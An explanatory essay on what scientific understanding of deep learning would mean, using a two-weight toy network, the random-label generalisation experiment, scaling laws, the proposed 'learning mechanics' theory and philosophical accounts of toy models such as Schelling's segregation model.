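# What counts as scientific understanding of deep learning, and what toy models contribute to it

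## What is a neural network's loss landscape, and what about deep learning is said not to be understood?

Deep learning is the branch of machine learning that uses neural networks with many layers. A neural network is a function that takes numbers as input, such as the pixels of a photograph, and outputs other numbers, such as a score for "cat" and a score for "dog". Its many adjustable numbers, called weights, determine the output for each input. A training procedure sets the weights by starting from random values and changing them little by little until the outputs come close to the right answers on a collection of examples. Image recognition, machine translation and the language models behind chatbots all use this procedure.

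A programmer can write the procedure in a few lines, but researchers have argued for about a decade over whether anyone understands it. Much of the evidence in that argument comes from toy models, which are deliberately simple, heavily idealised, and small enough to solve or inspect completely. A toy model with two weights is enough to introduce most of the vocabulary.

### Weights, loss and gradient descent

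Each layer of a network computes weighted sums of the previous layer's outputs, usually applies a simple nonlinear function to each sum, and passes the results on. The number of units in a layer is its width, and the number of layers is the network's depth. The loss is a single number that measures how wrong the network's outputs are on the training examples, and training adjusts the weights to reduce it. The loss landscape is the loss as a function of the weights, with the architecture and data fixed.

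Training moves downhill on this landscape by gradient descent. The gradient, ∇L, lists for each weight how fast the loss rises as that weight increases, so a step in the opposite direction lowers the loss, provided that the step is short enough:

w(t+1) = w(t) − η ∇L(w(t))

Here w(t) is all the weights after t steps, and η is the learning rate, or step size, which sets how far each step moves the weights. Full-batch gradient descent computes the gradient from all the training examples. In practice, people mostly use stochastic gradient descent, which estimates the gradient at each step from a small random batch. Learning rate, batch size, width, depth and the scale of the random starting weights are hyperparameters, settings chosen before training begins.

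Now take a network with two layers, one unit in each, and no nonlinear function. It multiplies its input x by w₁ and the result by w₂, so the output is w₁w₂x. Give it one training example, input 1 with correct answer 1, and let the loss be half the squared error:

L = ½(w₁w₂ − 1)²

This landscape is easy to draw, with w₁ running east, w₂ running north and the loss as height. The loss is zero along the curve w₁w₂ = 1, which forms a valley floor with two separate branches, one where both weights are positive and one where both are negative. The origin, between the branches, is a saddle, where the ground is level but falls away towards either branch. If both weights start at 0.5, the output is 0.25 and the loss is about 0.281. The slope is −0.375 for each weight, so a step with η = 0.1 moves both to 0.5375 and lowers the loss to about 0.253.

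Curvature measures how fast the slope of the loss changes from place to place. The Hessian is the table of all second derivatives of the loss, and its eigenvalues give the curvature along a set of perpendicular directions. The largest eigenvalue is called the sharpness. On the valley floor of the toy landscape, one eigenvalue is 0, because the loss does not change along the valley, and the other is w₁² + w₂². The sharpness is therefore 2 at the point (1, 1) and a little over 16 at (4, ¼), although the network computes the same function at both points. Sharpness in this sense is a property of the weights, not of the function, which is easy to overlook when flat valleys are proposed as the mark of a good solution.

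### Two surfaces that people confuse

The loss landscape has weights on its axes, and a training run is a path across it. The hyperparameter loss surface, also called the meta-loss landscape, is the loss reached at the end of training as a function of the hyperparameters, so each of its points represents an entire training run.

The toy network shows the difference between the loss landscape and the hyperparameter loss surface. Suppose both weights start at 0.5 again and we train for ten steps, changing only the learning rate η between runs. With η = 0.01, the weights barely move and the final loss is 0.253. With η = 0.5, the final loss is zero to the precision of an ordinary computer. With η = 1.2, the weights jump from one side of the valley to the other without settling, and the loss happens to be about 0.05 after the tenth step. With η = 3, the weights diverge. The loss landscape is the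 same in all four runs, and the four results are heights on the hyperparameter loss surface.

The hyperparameter loss surface also takes far more computation to map than the loss landscape. Finding each height requires a full training run, which can take weeks for a large model, rather than a single evaluation of the network on the data. A claim about the shape of one surface does not carry over to the other without further argument. For example, the toy landscape is smooth because it is a polynomial, but this does not settle how smoothly the final loss depends on η.

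### Known equations, and a charge of alchemy

Large networks follow the same update rule as the toy. Simon, Kunin and colleagues (2026), in *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning*, list the ingredients of a deep learning system as architecture, data, task and learning rule, and point out that all of them are explicit. Researchers can also record every weight, activation, gradient and loss value during training, which is more than a meteorologist or a biologist can hope for. What stands in the way of a theory, on their account, is complexity and not opacity. (They expect the theory to take the form of a "learning mechanics", modelled on physics.)

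Even in the toy model, neither weight has an equation of its own, because the slope for w₁, (w₁w₂ − 1)w₂, depends on both weights. In a network with a million weights in many nonlinear layers, each slope depends on a vast number of other weights and on every example in the batch. Nobody has a compact description of natural images or natural language as data, either. We can therefore know the equations of such a system without knowing what it will do.

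A public quarrel over this gap broke out in December 2017 at NIPS, a leading machine learning conference. Ali Rahimi of Google and Benjamin Recht had won its test-of-time award for their 2007 paper "Random Features for Large-Scale Kernel Machines" (NIPS, *opening remarks*). Rahimi told the audience that machine learning had become alchemy (Synced, 2017). According to a listener who posted lines from the talk in *NIPS 2017 videos (if anybody is interested)* (2017), he also complained that the field was applying brittle optimisation techniques to "loss surfaces we don't understand". In *An Addendum to Alchemy* (2017), Rahimi and Recht explained that they meant alchemy as a method that gets practical results, not as an insult, and that their concern was that understanding had fallen further and further behind those results. Live Science's *Google AI Expert* quotes Rahimi as writing that alchemy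 is fine for photo-sharing services, but that machine learning had since moved on to more serious uses.

Yann LeCun, then at Facebook, found the charge insulting and, more importantly, wrong. In *My take on Ali Rahimi's "Test of Time" award talk at NIPS*, he wrote that understanding is good but so is inventing new methods, and that in the history of technology the working artefact has almost always come before the theory. On this view, keeping to methods that theory already covers would be like looking for lost keys where the light is good, the image that gave *Looking for car keys under the streetlight* (2018) its title. The two sides seem to have disagreed more about priorities than about facts, since LeCun did not claim that the missing theory existed.

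### The random-label experiment

A year before the speech, Recht had helped turn the general complaint into a specific experiment on generalisation, which is a network's success on examples it was not trained on. The older explanation is roughly that if a family of functions is so limited that it can fit only a few of the patterns that data might show, and one of its members fits the data at hand, then the fit is unlikely to be an accident and should hold for new data too. Statisticians have several measures of how limited a family is, and theorems that use each measure to bound the gap between training error and error on new data.

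Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016), in *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*, tested whether networks are limited in this way. They took CIFAR10, a standard set of 50,000 small training images in ten classes, and replaced every label with a random one, so a picture of a frog might be labelled "truck" and nothing in the picture could help to predict its label. They then trained ordinary networks on this data without changing the hyperparameters. The table gives their results without explicit regularisation, meaning the penalties and other techniques added to reduce overfitting.

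| Network | Weights | Test accuracy, true labels | Training accuracy, random labels | Test accuracy, random labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small Inception (convolutional) | 1,649,402 | 85.75% | 100% | 9.78% |
| Small AlexNet (convolutional) | 1,387,786 | 76.07% | 99.82% | 9.86% |
| Three hidden layers of 512 units | 1,735,178 | 52.39% | 100% | 10.48% |
| One hidden layer of 512 units | 1,209,866 | 50.51% | 99.34% | 10.61% |

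With random labels, test accuracy can only match guessing among ten classes. The column before it is surprising because it shows that the networks memorised fifty thousand meaningless labels. This took only a small constant factor longer than learning the true ones. The networks could still memorise the labels when the images were replaced with random noise. On ImageNet, with about 1.28 million training images in a thousand classes, a larger Inception network reached 95.20% training accuracy on random labels without retuning. Zhang and colleagues also proved that a two-layer network with 2n + d weights can fit any labels on n examples with d input numbers each. For their cropped CIFAR10 images, that is 102,352 weights, about a sixteenth of the number in the small Inception.

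Between the two runs, the architecture, the number of weights, the optimiser and the images stayed the same, but the gap between training and test accuracy went from about 14 percentage points to about 90. No quantity that is equal in both runs can explain the difference. This rules out the VC dimension, which is the size of the largest set of examples that a family of functions can label in every possible way. It also rules out Rademacher complexity, which measures how well the family can match random labels on average. For networks that fit random labels almost perfectly, this measure is near its maximum of 1, and the resulting bound is trivial. Uniform stability, which measures how much a training algorithm's result can change when one example changes, is ruled out too because it takes no account of the labels.

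Explicit regularisation is not much better as the main explanation. Inception's test accuracy on CIFAR10 was 89.05% with random cropping and a penalty on large weights, and 85.75% with neither. Removing regularisation reduced accuracy more on ImageNet, from 77.84% to 59.80%, but random guessing would score only 0.1%.

All of this is consistent with the classical theorems. *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* (Sterkenburg, Herrmann and Romeijn, 2026) stresses that these theorems give conditions under which good generalisation is guaranteed for every possible source of data. Large networks do not meet those conditions. They may still generalise well on the data they actually get, but the theory then cannot explain why.

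### "Not so mysterious or different"

Five years after the experiment, the same group published an update under nearly the same title. *On the Generalization Mystery in Deep Learning* (2022) still found no satisfactory explanation in the large body of work that had followed the experiment. Wilson (2025) disagrees most directly and argues in *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different* that generalisation never needed rethinking.

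Wilson's main example is a toy model, a polynomial of very high degree, say 150, fitted to data with a penalty on each coefficient that grows with the power of x. If the points lie on a straight line, the penalty suppresses the higher powers and the fit is a straight line. If the points are noise, the polynomial uses the higher powers to pass through every one of them. It therefore fits noise perfectly and generalises well on structured data, as neural networks do, yet nobody thinks polynomials mysterious. Wilson argues that both combine a very flexible family of functions with a mild preference for simple ones. He calls this preference a soft inductive bias.

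He adds that an old kind of theorem covers the case. Before seeing any data, give each candidate function h a weight P(h), with all the weights adding up to at most 1. Then, with probability at least 1 − δ over the draw of n examples, every h satisfies

true error ≤ training error + √[(ln 1/P(h) + ln 1/δ) / 2n]

The bound no longer depends on the size of the family, only on the prior weight of the function that training found. If functions with short descriptions are given high prior weight, a trained network that compresses to a small file has a good guarantee, however many parameters it has. The compression must be drastic, because with 50,000 examples and δ = 0.05, a penalty of ten percentage points allows a description of only about 1,400 bits. Even so, Wilson cites a refined bound of this type, known as a PAC-Bayes bound, that guarantees at most 16.6% error on CIFAR10 for a network with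 millions of parameters.

Picard-Weibel, Clerico and colleagues (2025) prove in *How good is PAC-Bayes at explaining generalisation?* that, for most PAC-Bayes bounds, the best obtainable guarantee depends only on how training error is distributed among functions drawn from the prior. A good guarantee therefore requires a prior that already favours good functions. Many published bounds get such a prior by first training on part of the data. In thirteen of the fourteen cases that Picard-Weibel and colleagues checked, a plain test on the remaining data gave a better guarantee than the PAC-Bayes bound did. The compression bounds that Wilson relies on do not train the prior on data, but Picard-Weibel and colleagues think their success is due to the idea about compression rather than the PAC-Bayes theorem.

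Sterkenburg and colleagues argue that the classical theorems concern the simplicity of a whole family of functions and need no assumption that the world is simple. The newer accounts concern the simplicity of the individual function that training picks out, and the authors know of no theorem that ties this to generalisation without an assumption about the data. It is also not obvious which kind of simplicity to measure. Zhang and colleagues considered the norm of the solution, a measure of its size, in a linear model of handwritten digits. When they changed how they preprocessed the images, the norm rose from about 220 to 390 and the test error fell by half.

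Wilson answers that real-world data are also compressible, so the networks' bias toward compressible solutions suits them. He may well be right, and he makes a good case that fitting random labels is neither paradoxical nor peculiar to neural networks. But his explanation depends on the networks' bias matching the structure of real-world data, and he calls it an open question why larger networks should have a stronger bias toward compressible solutions. He also does not claim that deep learning is fully understood. The phenomena he sets aside as relatively distinctive to deep learning include representation learning, in which a network learns its own measure of which inputs are similar, and mode connectivity, the discovery that paths of nearly zero training loss connect the solutions of separate training runs.

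### Three things to understand

People who say that deep learning is not understood can mean different things. They may mean that nobody knows why training works, that is, why gradient descent so reliably reaches a low loss on a landscape with saddles and valleys in millions of dimensions. They may mean that nobody knows what a particular trained network computes, such as the steps by which it labels both a sailboat and a motorboat "boat". Researchers in mechanistic interpretability study this question by working out the internal features and algorithms that produce a trained network's behaviour. Or they may mean that nobody knows why the trained network generalises.

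An answer to one of these questions need not answer another. Zhang and colleagues concluded that the reason training is easy cannot be the reason networks generalise, since training went just as smoothly on random labels. The network that memorised random labels for CIFAR10 illustrates the difference between all three questions. Its training succeeded completely, yet it does not generalise at all, and the accuracy figures do not show how its 1.6 million weights store fifty thousand arbitrary labels.

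All three questions have short answers for the two-weight network. With a small enough learning rate, training follows the slope down to the valley floor from almost any starting point. The trained network returns its input unchanged. It will therefore be right about new inputs exactly when the correct answer is the input itself. Whether that is so depends on the data, and studying the network cannot establish it.

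## What would it take to say that deep learning is understood?

Questions about the two-weight network have short answers because a person can work out everything that happens in it. Nobody can do that with a large network, so anyone who claims to understand one has to say what they mean by "understand". Philosophers of science have proposed several standards for understanding, and deep learning can meet one and fail another.

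The well-known deductive account of explanation sets a standard that is too easy to meet. On this account, one explains an event by deducing it from laws and starting conditions. Engineers have then already explained every network they ever trained, because the update rule, the data, the starting weights and the order of the random batches together imply the final weights, and the training run is the deduction. Justin (2024), in *Deep Learning in Science*, reports an argument by Erasmus, Brunet and Fisher that complexity makes an explanation harder to understand without making it any less of an explanation. But a deduction with billions of steps does little to help someone predict what the next network will do.

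### What success would look like

Prediction is the easiest standard to check. Someone meets it by correctly stating in advance, within a known margin, what a network will do, whatever method they use. A person who knows no calculus could record the final loss of the two-weight network at a hundred learning rates and estimate the loss at a rate in between.

Causal explanation requires more. The philosopher James Woodward argues that explaining an outcome involves being able to answer what-if questions about how it would have differed if some cause had been different. For the two-weight network, we can answer many such questions using a quantity that stays fixed during training. The slope for w₁ is (w₁w₂ − 1)w₂ and the slope for w₂ is (w₁w₂ − 1)w₁, so when the steps are very small, w₁² and w₂² change at the same rate and c = w₁² − w₂² stays constant. A run that starts at (0.5, 0.5) has c =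 0 and must end at (1, 1), where the sharpness is 2. If it had started at (2, 0), c would have been 4, and the run would have ended near (2.06, 0.49), where the sharpness is about 4.47. In general, the final sharpness is √(c² + 4), which we can calculate from the starting weights without training the network.

Henk de Regt, another philosopher of science, is known for a standard of intelligibility. As Justin states it, a theory is intelligible to scientists if they can recognise its qualitatively distinct consequences without doing the exact calculation. The formula for the final sharpness easily meets this standard, because one can see from it that the more the two weights differ in size at the start, the sharper the place where training ends. Intelligibility also depends on the person, since an expert may immediately see a consequence that a beginner has to compute.

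Unification means accounting for many facts with few principles. Freeborn's *A Model of Understanding in Deep Learning Systems* (2026) is mainly about what networks themselves understand, but it contrasts the traditional scientific ideal of a small stock of reusable principles with competence spread over fragments that each work only locally. The fixed quantity c began as such a fragment. Researchers noticed it in linear networks and, as Simon and colleagues recount, later traced it to a symmetry, since doubling w₁ and halving w₂ leaves the output unchanged. Many nonlinear networks also have symmetries, including the attention layers of language models, and each continuous symmetry gives a conserved quantity.

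Engineers may care most about practical control, the ability to choose settings that give a desired result. Gradient descent can settle on the toy valley's floor only where the sharpness is below 2/η. The learning rate must therefore be below 1 for a run to finish at (1, 1), which is why the earlier run with η = 1.2 kept jumping across the valley. But people can also gain control by trial and error. Practitioners often double the learning rate when they double the batch size, and training then follows nearly the same course. The rule works even for people who have never heard of the stochastic differential equations that theorists have used to clarify it.

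In the toy model, one formula and a little algebra meet all of these standards, which may be why toy models are so satisfying. In large networks, a result can meet some of the standards without meeting the others, and the clearest example is the most important measurement in the field.

### Scaling laws: prediction without explanation

A scaling law relates a network's final loss on new data to the resources that went into it. Within one family of architectures, the loss falls as a power law in the number of weights, the amount of data and the computation spent on training. For the number of weights N alone, the law has the form

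L(N) = a N^(−α)

where a and α are constants that researchers fit to small training runs. On a graph with logarithmic axes this is a straight line with slope −α. Suppose, to take invented numbers, that networks with 10 million, 100 million and 1 billion weights reach losses of 4.00, 3.18 and 2.52. Each tenfold increase multiplies the loss by about 0.794, which corresponds to α = 0.1, so a network with 10 billion weights should reach about 2.00. A company can use a forecast like this to decide how to spend its computing budget before the large run begins.

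This is a success by the standard of prediction, and a surprising one for such a complicated system. But Simon and colleagues write that nobody knows why the loss follows a power law or what sets the exponent. They list several candidates, and simplified versions of two of them show why a good fit is not enough to identify the right explanation.

One explanation of why error falls as networks grow appeals to the geometry of the data. Suppose a network uses its N weights to divide the space of possible inputs into about N small regions, and its error is proportional to the width of a region. If the data vary in d independent ways, halving the width takes 2^d times as many regions, so the error falls as N^(−1/d). If d is 10, for example, the error falls as N^(−0.1).

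The other explanation is based on how often different tasks occur in the data. Suppose a network learns separate skills, the most common first, and has room for a number of them proportional to N. If examples require the k-th most common skill with a frequency proportional to k^(−1.1), then the remaining loss is the sum of the frequencies of all the skills the network has not learned. This sum falls roughly as N^(−0.1), which is the same exponent as in the first explanation.

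Both accounts fit the same straight line, but they predict different effects of changing the data. If rare skills became more common while the number of independent ways the data can vary stayed at ten, the exponent should change on the second account but not on the first. Someone with only the fitted line could not predict whether it would change. Simon and colleagues therefore consider the decisive test of a theory to be whether it can predict the exponent from measurements of the data, architecture and optimiser before anyone fits the curve. They point to some recent progress, but no existing framework does this reliably across realistic settings.

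The history of other sciences shows that an unexplained law can be a step toward an explanation. Kepler described the orbits of the planets decades before Newton explained them. Simon gave the example of gases in a 2026 interview with Imbue, an AI company that funds some of his work. He said it would have been much harder to guess the theory of molecules first and derive pressure from it than to start from measured relations between pressure, volume and temperature. These examples are a biased sample, though, because people remember the regularities that turned out to have a simple cause.

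### Learning mechanics

Simon and his co-authors have described in some detail what a finished theory should look like. It would cover the training process, the internal representations, the final weights and the performance of networks. Its name, "learning mechanics," comes from an analogy with physics, where mechanics studies how forces move objects through space. In training, gradients move the weights through the space of all possible weights until they settle in a low part of the loss landscape, much as a physical system settles where its potential energy is low.

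Learning mechanics would describe coarse statistics, such as the loss or the sharpness, rather than individual weights. It would also describe the average case, giving up the worst-case guarantees of the classical theorems on generalisation in return for an accurate account of what usually happens, as a physicist can state the pressure of a gas without predicting what a particular molecule will do. But Simon and colleagues warn that most coarse statistics follow no simple law, or seem not to until someone plots them against the right quantity.

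They offer five lines of evidence that such a theory is emerging. The first is that researchers can solve some simplified networks exactly. A deep linear network, which has no nonlinear functions, keeps much of the complicated training behaviour but can compute only linear functions of its input. A linearised network, which replaces the real one with its first-order approximation around the starting weights, has simple training behaviour but can compute nonlinear functions. Physicists similarly use the hydrogen atom to build intuition about harder cases. Researchers can solve networks that combine complicated training behaviour with nonlinear functions of the input only in special cases.

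Limits are another source of simplicity. A network becomes easier to describe as its width grows, much as a gas does as its number of molecules grows. A very wide network learns features if its final-layer weights shrink in proportion to 1/width, but if they shrink in proportion to 1/√width, its internal representations hardly change during training and it learns none. Many theorists regard real networks as rough approximations to infinite ones, as a grid of points approximates a flowing liquid. Simon and colleagues call this the Discretization Hypothesis and say it would be refuted by a general benefit of finite size that could not be achieved any other way.

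The paper also points to empirical laws, such as the scaling laws. Another is that when full-batch gradient descent trains a typical network, the sharpness (the largest eigenvalue of the loss Hessian) rises and then hovers near 2/η, where η is the learning rate. Above this value, gradient descent on a quadratic loss becomes unstable.

Hyperparameters provide the fourth line of evidence, by analogy with the Reynolds number. An engineer calculates this number from a pipe's width and the speed, density and viscosity of the fluid in it, and can then tell whether the flow will be smooth or turbulent without solving for the turbulence. The best-known counterpart in deep learning is the maximal update parameterisation (μP), a set of rules for scaling the initialisation and learning rate with network width. It lets engineers tune a small network and carry the settings over to a large one. In the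 Imbue interview, Simon compared this to testing a scale model before building the Golden Gate Bridge, which works only if engineers know how material properties change with size.

Finally, different networks often turn out alike. Diffusion models, which generate pictures from random noise, produce nearly identical pictures from the same noise even when their architectures differ. As language models improve, their internal representations grow more similar to those of vision models. If many systems share a behaviour, its explanation should depend only on what they have in common. Simon and colleagues concede, however, that the apparent convergence of representations depends heavily on how one measures similarity.

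The resemblance to physics comes partly from how the approaches were selected. Daniel Kunin, who wrote the paper with Simon, told Imbue that it concentrates on the approaches to deep learning theory its authors found most promising, rather than reviewing them all, and that those approaches all resemble physics. Simon recalled that the five headings began as advice for newcomers to the field. The selection doesn't undermine the individual results, but it makes the list weak evidence that the final theory will look like physics.

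The paper also sets out seven desiderata for the theory. Most of them correspond to one of the standards that philosophers have discussed.

| Desideratum | Requirement | Nearest standard |
|---|---|---|
| Fundamental | Start from first principles of training, and eventually derive any interim assumptions | Causal explanation |
| Mathematical | Make unambiguous quantitative statements | Prediction |
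| Predictive | Make claims that simple, repeatable measurements support | Prediction |
| Comprehensive | Cover training, internal representations and final weights in a single picture | Unification |
| Intuitive | Prefer simple insight to technical complexity | Intelligibility |
| Useful | Reduce hyperparameter tuning, guide the design of datasets, support safety work | Practical control |
| Humble | State where the theory stops applying | None |

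Humility may be the item that matters most for anyone who works with toy models. Simon and colleagues expect learning mechanics to break down in many small or handcrafted networks, and they accept this in exchange for a simple picture of realistic ones. Yet the solvable networks in their first line of evidence are small and handcrafted, and they mention in a footnote the view that a complete theory would have to cover such networks. Holding both positions requires a way to tell which small networks the theory should cover.

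### Would this be a theory of deep learning?

According to *Quick Paper Review*, a 2026 post on the forum LessWrong, the case that there will be some theory of deep learning is stronger than the case that the theory will be broad or useful. The post questions whether learning mechanics has helped engineers much so far. Its objection on breadth is that learning mechanics offers no hope of understanding the algorithm that any particular network has learned, let alone of auditing the network. On this view, learning mechanics would fall short of a scientific theory of deep learning even if it did everything its supporters want.

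A theory that predicts a network's loss may not explain how the network makes its decisions. If every wolf in the data stands on snow, a classifier that recognises wolves by their shape and one that relies on the snow in the background could have identical losses, and no theory of the loss would tell them apart. A theory of representations might show that they differ, but someone would still have to work out that one of them relies on snow.

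Simon and colleagues compare learning mechanics to physics, mechanistic interpretability to biology, and the study of a model's capabilities, personality and goals to psychology. The reviewer identifies this last level with behavioural evaluations. They think each level needs its own science because meaningful categories resist mathematical description. For example, nobody can write down a formula that separates cats from dogs by their pixel values, which is why people train networks to do it. Simon told Imbue that it is very difficult to explain cognition from quantum physics alone, but that atomic physics is necessary to explain why neurons fire. A project at the University of Bern similarly lists the lack of a "theory of deep learning" and the lack of "interpretability" as separate gaps.

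The authors also expect a theory of training to help interpretability research. Interpretability researchers often assume that a feature corresponds to a direction in the space of a network's activations, or that only a few features are active on any one input. A theory of training could show when such assumptions hold and explain why a mechanism forms at all, as evolution explains why animals have their organs.

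The remaining dispute is mostly about the title. Nobody holds it against physics that it does not explain digestion, but nobody calls physics a theory of life either. The reviewer's complaint about the name seems fair, and it leaves the research programme where it was. For someone who wants to know whether a particular model is safe to use, though, the difference is not verbal, since that person is asking about one network and not about typical ones. (Researchers at the Alignment Research Center, a non-profit, have set the bar higher still and want full understanding of single networks, starting with tiny ones.)

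A commenter on the review proposed that the missing piece is a theory of data. The commenter argued that because sophisticated mathematics has explained so little about the largest models, the important complexity probably lies in the data they learn from. The reviewer replied in *Quick Paper Review* that the random-label experiment had already shown that a theory of generalisation must take into account the particular function learned, if not the data itself, and asked why anyone should assume that an adequate explanation exists. Simon and colleagues think researchers need both a theory of the structure in data and a theory of how networks learn it. None of them can point to a theory of natural images or language that could be used to test the idea.

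### Understanding a network, and understanding with one

Philosophers who write about deep learning have often asked the related question of whether scientists can use a network they do not understand to understand something else, such as a disease.

Sullivan, in *Understanding from Machine Learning Models*, argues that scientists can understand a phenomenon using a model whose workings are opaque to them. Scientists constantly rely on procedures whose details they ignore. A climate modeller may need a program to calculate factorials, but it makes no difference which of several methods the program uses. Sullivan thinks understanding is limited mainly by link uncertainty, a lack of evidence connecting the model to the phenomenon. This can be as serious a problem for a fully transparent model as for an opaque one.

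Sullivan's main example is Deep Patient, a network trained on the medical records of more than 700,000 people. Its developers tested its predictions on 76,214 patients and 78 medical problems, and it raised predictive accuracy by 15%. Sullivan argues that one can use the network to explain how it is possible to predict schizophrenia from past records alone. One cannot use it to explain why a patient develops schizophrenia, but she attributes this to missing scientific evidence about the indicators in the records rather than to the network's opacity.

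Räz and Beisbart reject this conclusion. According to Justin's summary of part of their reply, successful prediction, explanations of what is possible and hints for further research are all necessary for understanding, but too far from an actual explanation to provide much of it. Räz and Beisbart also reject the comparison with factorials. A factorial has a one-line definition, so the modeller knows exactly what the hidden code computes. But nobody has a definition of the function that assigns the right digit to every handwritten numeral, and the function can't be given as a list either, because there are about 10^236 possible black-and-white images of 28 by 28 pixels.

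Their central argument concerns generalisation. If nobody knows why a network succeeds on new cases, it may be succeeding for the wrong reasons, and an explanation scientists draw from it may be false. Sullivan acknowledges this danger and mentions a classifier that used snowy backgrounds to tell wolves from dogs. She thinks researchers can know enough about a network through indirect checks such as saliency maps, which highlight the parts of an image that mattered most to the output. Räz and Beisbart answer that a saliency map covers one image at a time and reveals little about how the network behaves in general.

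The two sides also disagree about how to classify a network's reliance on snow. Sullivan treats it as a problem with the link between the model and the world. Räz and Beisbart argue that discovering this reliance means learning something about the network, so one cannot reduce link uncertainty while leaving the model itself a mystery. They seem right about this. But they accept that scientists can gain a weaker kind of understanding from opaque networks, such as knowledge of which things go together, and deny only that this amounts to knowing why. Beisbart has since tried, in *Digging deeper with deep learning* (2025), to state the conditions under which networks do give people explanatory understanding. In *Don't Fear the Bogeyman*, Crook and Kästner deny that neuroscientists who use deep networks face any fundamental trade-off between prediction and understanding.

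Räz has separately proposed a way to explain the networks themselves, based on Wesley Salmon's account of statistical relevance. For Salmon, one explains an outcome by sorting cases into groups by relevant factors until further sorting no longer changes the probability of the outcome within any group. A network sorts images in roughly this way when it discards everything except what bears on the label. The proposal makes the idea of a relevant feature precise, but it does not identify causes. As long as wolves and snow appear together, snow is statistically relevant to the label "wolf", and sorting by snow works well, but it gives the wrong label when a wolf is on grass.

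### The illusion of understanding

People can feel that they understand something when they do not. In 2002 the psychologists Leonid Rozenblit and Frank Keil asked people to rate how well they understood everyday devices such as zippers and flush toilets, and then to write out step by step how the devices work. Writing the explanations tested the participants' sense of understanding for the first time, and they lowered their ratings afterward.

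The two-weight network can produce the same effect. Suppose someone has learned that training rolls downhill to the valley floor, and is asked where it ends if the weights start at 0.5 and −0.5. With small steps, both weights shrink towards zero at the same rate, so training heads straight for the saddle at the origin and the loss stops falling at 0.5. Someone who gives the natural answer, that training reaches one of the valley's two branches, has mistaken a picture of a rolling ball for an understanding of the equations.

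The test is to ask the person a new question and record their prediction before running the experiment. Researchers take the same precaution with networks when they test them on examples held out of training. Freeborn distinguishes a system that memorises its examples from one whose compact internal model supports reliable predictions in new conditions, and the distinction also applies to people and their theories. An explanation known to fit only the results it was built to explain is like a network that has perfect training accuracy but has never been tested. The random-label experiment tested the field's familiar explanation of generalisation in this way, and the explanation failed.

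Another useful test is to remove what an explanation is supposed to explain and see whether the explanation changes. In 2018 Adebayo and colleagues replaced networks' trained weights with random ones and redrew the saliency maps. The maps from some widely used methods changed little, so they could not have been showing what the networks had learned, however convincing they looked.

According to *Quick Paper Review*, research in learning mechanics has so far been used mainly to produce more research that explains already known phenomena. If so, much of it has yet to be tested by its predictions. μP is one exception. It implies that the best learning rate should stay almost constant as a network gets wider, which anyone can check by training networks of several widths. Theories of training near the stability limit are another exception, and Simon and colleagues report that their quantitative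 predictions about the path of the weights closely match experiments.

Passing such a test supports only the kind of claim it tests. Someone who correctly forecasts the loss of a network ten times larger has shown they can predict loss, but they may not know how the scaling exponent would change if the data changed, or which algorithm the larger network will learn.

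## What can a toy model explain about a real system?

The formula for the final sharpness of the two-weight network is exact, but the network has no practical use. Philosophers of science ask whether simple models of planets, fluids and cities help to explain the real ones, and the same question applies to the two-weight network and larger networks. Reutlinger, Hangleiter and Hartmann (2016), in *Understanding (With) Toy Models*, point out that such a model can idealise by leaving something out, as when a physicist ignores the colour of a pendulum, or by putting in something false, as when an economist assumes perfectly rational buyers.

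Toy models are therefore false if taken literally, yet most philosophers hold that an explanation must be at least approximately true. Reutlinger and colleagues call this the veridicality condition. Much of the debate is about whether a toy model can meet it.

### A planet and a city

Reutlinger and colleagues call a toy model embedded if it is a simplified application of a well-confirmed theory. Their main example contains only the Sun and one planet, and Newton's laws imply that this planet moves in an ellipse. An astronomer can use the same laws to calculate how much difference the missing bodies make. For example, even when Jupiter is at its nearest, the Sun pulls on the Earth about 18,000 times as hard as Jupiter does. Adding Jupiter and then the other planets makes the predicted orbit more accurate.

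The ellipse is approximately true of the real Earth, so the model gives a how-actually explanation, an account of how the orbit in fact comes about. For this, Reutlinger and colleagues require the theory to justify the idealisations in a way that fits the veridicality condition. The theory will not justify them for every question. In a model with one planet, the orbit repeats forever, but the real planets disturb one another enough that nobody can calculate their positions a hundred million years ahead.

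Other toy models are autonomous, meaning that they do not belong to any well-confirmed theory. The standard example is the economist Thomas Schelling's 1971 model of segregation. Agents of two groups start at random places on a grid, where each has up to eight neighbours. An agent is content if at least 30% of its neighbours belong to its own group, so an agent with eight neighbours needs three from its own group. If it has only two, it moves to a place where it would be content. Its move may push an old or new neighbour below 30%, causing that agent to move too. The grid ends up divided into large single-group areas, although every agent would have accepted a mixed neighbourhood.

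Schelling's model leaves out incomes, house prices and landlords who discriminate, all of which are present in real segregated cities. Reutlinger and colleagues consider three ways of arguing that the model still explains how these cities became segregated. The first is to add the missing factors, but no theory of cities shows how to do it. The second is to argue that the factors are irrelevant, which is hard to believe of income. The third is to say that the model describes a tendency that cities have when nothing interferes, but something always interferes, and nobody has laws for combining this tendency with others.

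They conclude that the model, like some but not all other autonomous models, gives a how-possibly explanation, an account of how segregation could come about. Schelling's model thus counts against the belief that only strong prejudice can segregate a city. Gelfert (2019) similarly holds in *Probing Possibilities* that toy models give us knowledge of what there could be. A how-possibly model can also lead to a better one. In a toy model of incomes by the physicists Drăgulescu and Yakovenko, randomly chosen pairs of people repeatedly pool their money and split it at random. A later version, in which people hold back some savings, fits the data on incomes more closely.

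More realism usually makes a model harder to grasp. The sociologist Peter Hedström used demographic records to build a model of unemployment in Stockholm with 87,924 agents. Reutlinger and colleagues doubt that anyone can grasp the model well enough to understand unemployment with it. Large neural networks have the same problem.

Their argument about Schelling relies on the lack of laws for combining tendencies, but a more direct test is to ask whether cities would still be segregated if their residents had no mild preference of this kind. Many probably would be. Surveys in the United States have found that many people want most of their neighbours to be from their own group, and discrimination in housing can segregate a city whatever its residents prefer. So we can doubt that mild preferences are the actual cause without knowing how all the causes combine.

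### Must a toy model resemble its target?

In *It's Not a Game*, Nguyen (2019) attributes the puzzle to the assumption that an accurate model has to resemble its target. A metro map shows winding tunnels as straight lines, but it doesn't mislead anyone who knows how to read it. On his reading, we should infer from Schelling's grid that a city whose residents have weak preferences about their neighbours' skin colour is susceptible to segregation, not that Chicago will divide after a few rounds of moves. He argues that toy models give up precision for generality but can be as accurate as complicated ones.

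Nguyen also thinks it plausible that Schelling's model gives a how-actually explanation of segregation, one that identifies its actual cause. This does not follow, because the model can be right that a city is susceptible to segregation and wrong about what segregated it. A dry forest is susceptible to lightning even if an arsonist burned it down. The claim of susceptibility is also hard to refute, since a city can be susceptible to segregation whether or not it is segregated.

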